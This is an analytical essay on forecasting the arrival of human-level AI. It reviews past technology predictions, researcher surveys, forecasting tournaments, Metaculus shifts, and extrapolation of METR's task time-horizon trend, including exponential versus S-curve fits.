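Optimists about atomic energy had a poor record too. Badash and colleagues describe an American chemist asking in 1900 whether discs of radium would soon light people's bicycles. A few years later the press was reporting that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. By 1933 Rutherford had heard such promises for three decades, and anyone who had bet against them each year would have won every time. With enough people guessing, someone will get the year nearly right by luck, as H. G. Wells did in his novel *The World Set Free*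 (1914). He put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, and Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a nuclear chain reaction was "Nuts!" When another physicist asked what he meant, Fermi said that there was a remote possibility, which he put at 10 percent. The later success of chain reactions doesn't refute that forecast, so his response is less damning than "Nuts!" suggests.

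In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He had made the remark after a discouraging season of glider tests, and his recollection is the only evidence for it. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wright told his audience that he had avoided predictions ever since.

To find out how often experts are too pessimistic, someone has to question a whole group before the answer is known. David Levy did this in 1989, when he asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 people whose answers MIRI reports, 13 named a year between 1992 and 1995, one correctly named 1997, 28 named later years and one said never. They worked on chess programs, yet about twice as many were too late as too early.

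In 1990 Kurzweil extended the steady improvement in chess programs and came very close to predicting the right year for a computer to beat the world champion. But Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted in the 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and it took about forty. By 1989 forecasters had two decades of regular progress to extend, and they knew from the human champion's rating how much better programs had to get. Forecasters of human-level AI have some trends to extend, but no agreed level at which AI would count as human-level.

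Extending trends worked less well for Kurzweil's broader forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge whether they had come true by 2011, two years late. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. That is a respectable score for specific claims made ten years ahead. Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another, which is a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster judge the predictions.

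### How often progress jumps

Rutherford's case suggests that a trend can be a poor guide when a new discovery is about to break it. To find out how common such breaks are, the research group AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of sudden technological change and looked for historical data on the most promising (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length and lamp brightness.

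The group measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years.

Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a hundred years of progress in at least one trend, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one of these large, clear jumps. The share among ordinary trends is probably lower, since the group picked trends that seemed likely to have such jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* also found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies.

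Nuclear weapons were one of the ten discontinuities in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). Grace calculates that, for the same weight, explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength over a thousand years, and that the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The others include an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cables and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than theory had seemed to allow.

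Flight is a more useful comparison for AI. The speed of aeroplanes rose fairly smoothly from 1903, but ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when a plane first had the range to cross without stopping and roughly quadrupled the record speed. If the Wrights' first plane could have flown that far, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Smooth progress in one ability can therefore cause a sudden jump in what people can do with it. Something similar could happen with AI if companies can't give it a whole job until it makes few enough mistakes to work unsupervised.

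Many famous advances produced no clear jump in progress. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Chess ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and penicillin didn't noticeably change the trend in American deaths from syphilis. So an important new idea may fit within an existing trend, and forecasters who extend that trend may get the date right without foreseeing the idea.

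On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1% per decade. That average may understate the risk for anyone extending a curve to 2028, because it includes many centuries in which little changed, and nine of the ten jumps have happened since 1850. Fairly sharp changes in the rate of progress were more common than the largest jumps. Grace found at least one in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change came at the same time as a jump. Forecasters who extend a curve therefore have at least as much reason to worry about its slope changing as about a single jump.

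### Three recent predictions

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later, programs could match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular disease in an X-ray, but hospitals still needed radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more of them than in 2016. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice was worse than his forecast, because a hospital that followed it would have run short of radiologists even if the software had arrived only a few years late.

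In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. The first prediction was wrong for the software industry as a whole. Google, which uses AI heavily, said in October 2025 that AI was generating nearly half of its code. Amodei said that month that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. The second prediction came true first for individuals. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, said at the end of 2025 that the tool had written all of his contributions to it for a month. Amodei may have been extrapolating from his own surroundings, where his predictions were roughly right, to a wider industry that was changing more slowly.

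In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that he presented as his median guess about the future. He expected chatbots to become popular, companies to invest heavily in them, and people to get more out of language models by having them work through problems in many steps. For 2024 he guessed that the largest training run would have used about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is close to outside estimates for the largest models of that period.

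He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another, but Meta's Cicero was already scoring among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, but this has happened much less than he described.

This is a much better record than Simon's, and Kokotajlo made enough specific claims for readers to check. But the story stops in 2026, before human-level AI arrives, so it doesn't test his prediction of when that will happen. It is also famous largely because it was accurate. Other people wrote scenarios of the 2020s that few now reread, and a fair estimate of how accurate such scenarios are would have to include them.

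## Surveys of researchers and scored forecasts

Published predictions come only from people who chose to publish them. Researchers can avoid this selection bias by asking everyone in a chosen group the same question and counting all the answers. They can also ask about events a year or two away and score the answers afterwards.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace's team surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey that another team ran in 2019. It used a slightly easier definition of human-level AI, which was machines that can do all, or almost all, of the tasks people now do. The dates are the years by which the pooled answers put the chance of human-level AI at 50%.

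| Survey | Answers (response rate) | AI can do all tasks | AI can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier over the next 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues gave much the same answers as the others.

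Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 it moved later. The 13-year shift looks more like a change in general outlook than the result of many revised forecasts for particular tasks.

The pooled dates also hide a lot of disagreement. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The 2023 average gives a 10% chance of AI that can do all tasks by 2027. Everyone giving a 10% chance would produce that average, but so would one researher in ten being sure of it and the rest ruling it out. The real answers lie between these extremes and vary widely. In all three of the team's surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI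 much sooner than those who took it in North America.

Only 15% of the people invited to the survey responded, and they may have been mostly those with strong views about AI. Grace and colleagues offered payment, gave few hints about the subject in the invitation, and found no large bias when they checked. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, which also suggests little bias but gives less reason to trust the accuracy of their forecasts.

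Surveys of other groups have given different dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 2012–13 survey with a median estimate of 2040, in which people working on AGI gave the earliest answers. The researchers surveyed in 2023 therefore expected human-level AI later than that group had a decade before.

### How the wording changes the date

Grace's team assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations in 2023 can't be due to different kinds of people answering. The gap was more than sixty years in every wave. Before answering the question about occupations, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well have led them to give later dates. Only the question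 about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it's hard to see how that could account for 69 years.

The forecasts also depended on the form of answer requested. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought human-level AI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years after the survey, and the second group's implied the same chance by 2057, 34 years after it. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups' answers.

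Either change of wording therefore had a bigger effect than the year in which ChatGPT appeared. This is a good reason not to quote 2047 as what AI researchers believe. A change between two surveys with the same wording is better evidence, because any bias from the wording should be about the same in both.

We can already check one of the 2023 answers. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, which puts the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. An early event doesn't refute a 50% date, but the 20-year gap was clearly wrong, because AI either did the two things in the opposite order or became capable of both within a few years.

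In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about methods, not dates, though people sometimes quote the result as evidence that AGI is far off. A researcher can think that scaling will fail and still expect someone to find the missing ideas within ten years, and by 2025 companies were no longer relying on scale alone.

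Newer surveys of this kind are scarce. Grace mentioned a 2024 wave in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), but answers from 2024 would also predate most recent progress in AI.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has been surveying the same panel of experts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations of their answers. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

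About half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. So someone who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range of possible outcomes.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's most recent AGI forecasts, from April and May 2026, with a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

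The 2050 date is also conditional. The institute asked for the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the date if that happens. The median expert put the chance at 80%, so multiplying the probability attached to each date by 80% gives a rough overall probability.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
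| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050. The figures are approximate, because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date. The event being forecast is also the panel members' agreement that AGI has arrived, which might come years after AGI itself. The arguments of late 2026 show that some people announce AGI long before others will.

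The institute itself once misread a question of this type. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually say each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first presented as a probability. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute changed the wording after readers objected.

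The same expected share can reflect very different forecasts. Suppose every expert thinks there is a 20% chance that 95% of the panel will choose "rapid", and an 80% chance that only 5% will. The expected share is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%, or 23%. It is also 23% if every expert is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", but in that case they see no chance that most of the panel will. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* adds that people had only those three descriptions to choose from, so anyone expecting something else had to pick the nearest.

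### The tournament of 2022

The institute can now also score a set of older forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 with 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another, and could win money for accurate forecasts and good explanations. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

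One question described an advanced AI that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date as 2060 and the experts' as 2046. Another question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered. Samotsvety, another group of forecasters with strong records, gave a 31% chance in January 2023 that by 2030 an AI would pass a Turing test against a top human with expert advisers. The two events differ, and ChatGPT was released between the two groups' forecasts, but forecasters with strong records evidently don't hold similar views about AI.

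The participants' own forecasts were also sometimes inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median 15% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Yet they gave only a 5% chance of such a year by 2100. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

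By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
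| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI reached that level less than three years after the tournament closed.

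The table is strong evidence that the superforecasters underestimated language models, but it isn't four separate pieces of evidence. All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so someone who missed that would have got all four wrong. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four together would have been about 1 in 32,000, and the AI experts' about 1 in 500. If one surprise caused every error, the superforecasters' probability could have been as high as 2.3%.

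Superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

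Individual participants also failed to beat the two simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. This gives some support to forecasting by extending trends. However, many of the questions concerned slow changes or rare events, which suit such simple methods, and it isn't clear that the arrival of human-level AI is a question of that kind.

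### What a one-year score can show

Forecasters with early dates for AGI did better in 2025. About a year beforehand, a group of them predicted scores on several AI tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction was close on most tests of skills related to AI research but too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. The group's median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

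Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose one expects it in 2030 and another in 2050, and both predict that the best score on a programming test will rise from 60% to 75% next year. They disagree about what happens after models have learned everything such tests measure, for instance whether learning on the job will require a new idea. If the score does reach 75%, both forecasters will have been equally accurate, and the result will give us no reason to prefer either date.

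Scoring one-year forecasts can still identify people who forecast the near future badly. If someone expects a late date mainly because they think language models have stopped improving, and they are wrong two years in a row, they have lost their main reason for that date. The same goes for someone who expects an early date because they keep predicting, wrongly, that AI will replace most programmers within the year. But most long-range forecasts don't include such specific predictions about the next year.

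The tournament's organisers compared participants' short-run accuracy with the risks they assigned to various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The comparison concerns risk rather than dates, and 38 questions are a small sample. But the results so far do not show that the most accurate participants favoured one side.

### The date that kept moving

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, and the site combines the forecasts into one. In October 2022, its two questions about AGI had medians of 2028 for the easier definition and 2040 for the harder one. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and had dropped to 2031 by 2025. Over about five years, the expected wait fell from around 50 years to around five. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of experts and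 finds that all of them shortened their estimates but none seems especially reliable.

These shifts have changed what people mean by a long timeline. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant that very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign of it arriving for at least 30. By 2025, many people who considered themselves sceptics were giving dates 10 or 20 years away. This change may be limited mainly to people close to the AI industry. A reader of Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them, with one saying "not in our lifetimes".

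Forecasts have moved earlier for years, which suggests that forecasters react too slowly and may be a reason to pick an earlier date now. Someone who expects to raise her probability for 2035 next year, without knowing of any particular news to come, should raise it today. But a long run of changes in the same direction can also come from one big surprise, such as how much language models could do, whose consequences took several years to become clear. The pattern also can't be extended far. The Metaculus date came forward by eight years between 2023 and 2025, and another move of that size would have put AGI in 2023. Some forecasters have also moved their dates later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were among the earliest and got later between 2023 and early 2026.

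### Correcting for past errors

A crude correction would be to shorten the forecasts for advanced AI by the same proportion as the forecasts for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad turned out to be too long. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the medal to take 13 years, but it took less than three, about a fifth as long. They expected advanced AI to take 38 years, which the correction shortens to a date of about 2031. The experts expected eight years for the medal and 24 for advanced AI, and the same calculation also gives about 2031.

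The agreement partly reflects which forecasts we can score so far. A forecast of when AI will do something can be scored as soon as AI does it, so achievements that arrive earlier than predicted are scored first. If forecasters had named 2035 for ten achievements, and half came early and half late, we would see only early ones in 2026. The questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY don't have this problem, because they asked for the score on a fixed date, and forecasters guessed too low on those as well. So forecasters did underestimate progress, but by less than the Olympiad result suggests.

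These errors also concern tests with definite answers, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts about AI's effects on work have often been wrong in the other direction, predicting change too early, as Geoffrey Hinton's did for radiologists. Human-level AI has to do both what tests measure and what made radiologists hard to replace. Someone who corrects only for the first kind of error will predict too early a date.

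Forecasters may also have already corrected for their past mistakes, so adjusting their new forecasts could count the same evidence twice. The panel's record suggests that they haven't fully corrected. In one survey, its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. Later scores could be lower because the problems change, but the experts' forecast still appears too low.

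The panel's forecasts again looked low in the spring of 2026. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Some correction to the panel's forecasts for tasks like these therefore seems justified, but it would be better to ask why they were low than to shorten every predicted wait by the same proportion.

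Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, publicly corrected her own forecast. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete half the time by the end of the year. The best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, could then complete tasks of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end, but she chose a median of 24 because progress might have sped up recently. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

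Within weeks, METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She treated the 12-hour estimate as rough, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. But the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 test tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. With ten months of progress left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of it. Her new guess for the year-end time horizon was more than 100 hours.

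Cotra also had a reason to expect a faster rise from then on. A one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before, but a project that takes one person months usually consists of smaller pieces. If AI can reliably do two-week pieces, teams of AIs might handle projects of almost any length, with some managing the others. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months and require understanding the whole.

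METR's later figure for public models, up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, is close to Cotra's January median and far below her February guess. But the two sets of tasks aren't comparable, and the same models might score well over 100 hours on the old kind, so the headline numbers alone don't show that she was right the first time and then overcorrected.

In her February essay, Cotra also reconsidered a more important forecast. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who usually expected faster progress than she did, told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again. She considered full automation much more likely within three to five years than within one, because models still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. But she wrote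 that she could no longer find a solid trend to extend that would show full automation wasn't about to happen.

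## Extrapolating measured trends in what AI can do

Cotra forecast AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 by extending a curve that METR had been plotting since March 2025. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, described METR's test as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If any measured trend can be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, it is probably this one.

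### From timed tasks to a doubling time

The method starts with a set of tasks that both people and AIs attempt. *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR had 228 by January 2026. Most involve software or machine learning. The shortest are small steps in a programmer's work, and the longest take a person more than eight hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

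METR then recruits software engineers and times them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the task's human time is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 75. METR has no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

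Next, each AI attempts each task several times without help. A time horizon of five hours refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, even if the AI finishes them in minutes.

The AI's successes and failures are then used to fit a curve. If *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. When the chance of success is 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the time horizon is the *t* that makes the right side zero, which is 2^(α/β).

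One such curve is that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even over about 3.4 doublings of task length, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 60% chance of completing a task of about two and a half hours and a 40% chance of completing one of just over nine and a half hours.

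The last step is to plot the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates. METR uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling covers the same distance, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.5 was released nine months later, and METR now puts its time horizon at 320 minutes. Going from 60 to 320 minutes takes 2.4 doublings, which over nine months is one every 3.7 months.

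This procedure doesn't force the points to lie near a line. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates aren't used to estimate the time horizons, so the exponential growth is a real pattern in the results, and they don't dispute it.

### A curve that got steeper

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it revised its tasks, removing or rewriting some that were confusing or easy to cheat on and increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time then depended on both which tasks METR used and which year it started counting from.

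| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The revision made recent growth look faster because it lowered the estimates for older models, by 57% for one version of GPT-4, and raised those for newer ones, by 55% for GPT-5. The starting year mattered more than the revision, because growth was more than twice as fast since 2024 as since 2019. A forecaster who extends the curve has to decide whether the recent pace will last.

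Time horizons had been growing about threefold a year before 2024 and were growing about tenfold a year by the time of *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay written after the revision. The essay predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Companies can multiply their spending on reinforcement learning many times over only while it is a small part of their budget.

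The pace showed no sign of slowing by November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

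Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies had tried hardest to improve their models and computers can check the answers. It found no such speedup on WeirdML, a test in which models had no external tools, though there were too few older results to rule one out. The 3.6-month doubling time may therefore apply only to some of the work that human-level AI would have to do.

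### Where the line leads

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between today's time horizon and some target, then multiplies by the doubling time. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times today's horizon of 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. At the current pace, those doublings together take between nine and ten months. The table counts from November 2026 and also gives the waits at the old doubling time of seven months.

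| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9–10 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 months (spring 2030) | 81 months (summer 2033) |

We can't tell from the trend which of these targets, if any, amounts to human-level AI. A work-month might be enough if people can divide most large projects into month-long pieces, as Cotra thought might be possible. A work-year seems more appropriate for projects like designing an aircraft or writing a doctoral thesis, where what people learn in the first months shapes the later work. Someone who thinks good judgement comes from decades of experience could insist on a whole career. If human-level AI has to learn a new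 job as people do, or do physical work, no time horizon on METR's tasks is enough, because those tasks don't require either ability.

Forecasters therefore have to choose the target themselves to get a date from the curve, and they usually have much less evidence for it than for the slope. At the current pace, though, moving the target from a month to a career, almost 500 times as long, delays the date by less than three years, compared with about five at the old pace. So someone who accepts the current pace and any target in the table should expect human-level AI by about 2030. To expect it much later, they have to doubt that the curve will continue or that it measures the right thing.

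### Exponential or S-curve

An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits one to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Growth on the fitted curve slows after 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. The S-curve matches the data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

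This comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They chose the curve that minimised errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm, which gives less weight to large misses on the newest models. Their curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two, and they measured each curve's error on the same models they had used to fit it. They presented the result as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile and said they were not attempting a rigorous forecast of their own.

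Their curve nonetheless implies that time horizons will level off at roughly three hours. An S-curve of this type is at half its final height at its turning point, and the best models at that point, in June 2025, had time horizons of about an hour and a half. Opus 4.5 had already exceeded three hours when the paper came out, and Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours.

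Ge and colleagues also tried a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the ability to reason at length, which companies began to train for in 2024. The first curve turned in November 2024, and the second was due to turn on 6 June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. But by November, time horizons had passed the old exponential. Doubling every seven months from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would have given about 17 hours by then, and METR measured up to 27 hours. The tasks had changed in between, and a line fitted through many models could hide a slowdown of a few months, but the levelling-off predicted for the summer has not been visible so far.

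The reasoning behind the two-curve model doesn't depend on those dates. Ge and colleagues prove that several S-curves multiplied together can keep growing rapidly while some of them have yet to turn, and that growth levels off after the last one turns. If AI progress works like this, it stays exponential only while people keep finding new methods as important as training models to reason. Anyone who extends METR's line is then partly assuming that people will keep making such discoveries about as often as they have since 2019.

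Watching for the curve to bend gives little warning of a ceiling. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose the ceiling is 270 hours and the time horizon would double every 3.6 months without it. At 27 hours, a tenth of the ceiling, the time horizon would be doubling every 4 months, a difference too small to detect reliably in METR's data. Yet a time horizon of one work-month would be about 14 months away, instead of nine or ten without a ceiling, and AI would never reach a work-year.

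Since the data can't rule out a ceiling just above today's models, it helps to know how trends have behaved elsewhere. In Scott Alexander's examples of birth rates and solar power, forecasters expected the trend to level off too early. But he picked those examples because the forecasters were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often trends continue.

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond made a more systematic test in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They collected the historical costs of 53 technologies, went back to earlier points in each record, extended the trend using only the data available at that point, and compared the forecast with what happened. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* years of data, is proportional to

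√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from random ups and downs, which partly cancel out. The second comes from misjudging the slope, and it dominates in the long run because a small mistake in the slope adds to the error every year. With seven years of data, roughly what METR has, the typical error is 1.5 times as large two years ahead as it is one year ahead, and 4.6 times as large ten years ahead.

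These errors are on a logarithmic scale, so they compound. If the typical error is a factor of two after one year, it is a factor of about 2.8 after two years and about 24 after ten. But on a curve that doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 24 is only about 17 months of progress. A forecast of something growing this fast can therefore be very wrong about its level in a given year and still be nearly right about when it reaches a given level.

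This holds only if the underlying rate of progress is constant apart from random noise, as Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes, but METR's doubling time has roughly halved since its first report. Farmer and Lafond's data also concerned costs, and the past costs of solar panels may not be a good guide to how AI abilities develop. The formula therefore gives a minimum for the uncertainty, and a forecaster has to add the chance that the rate of progress changes.

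### What an hour on the curve is worth

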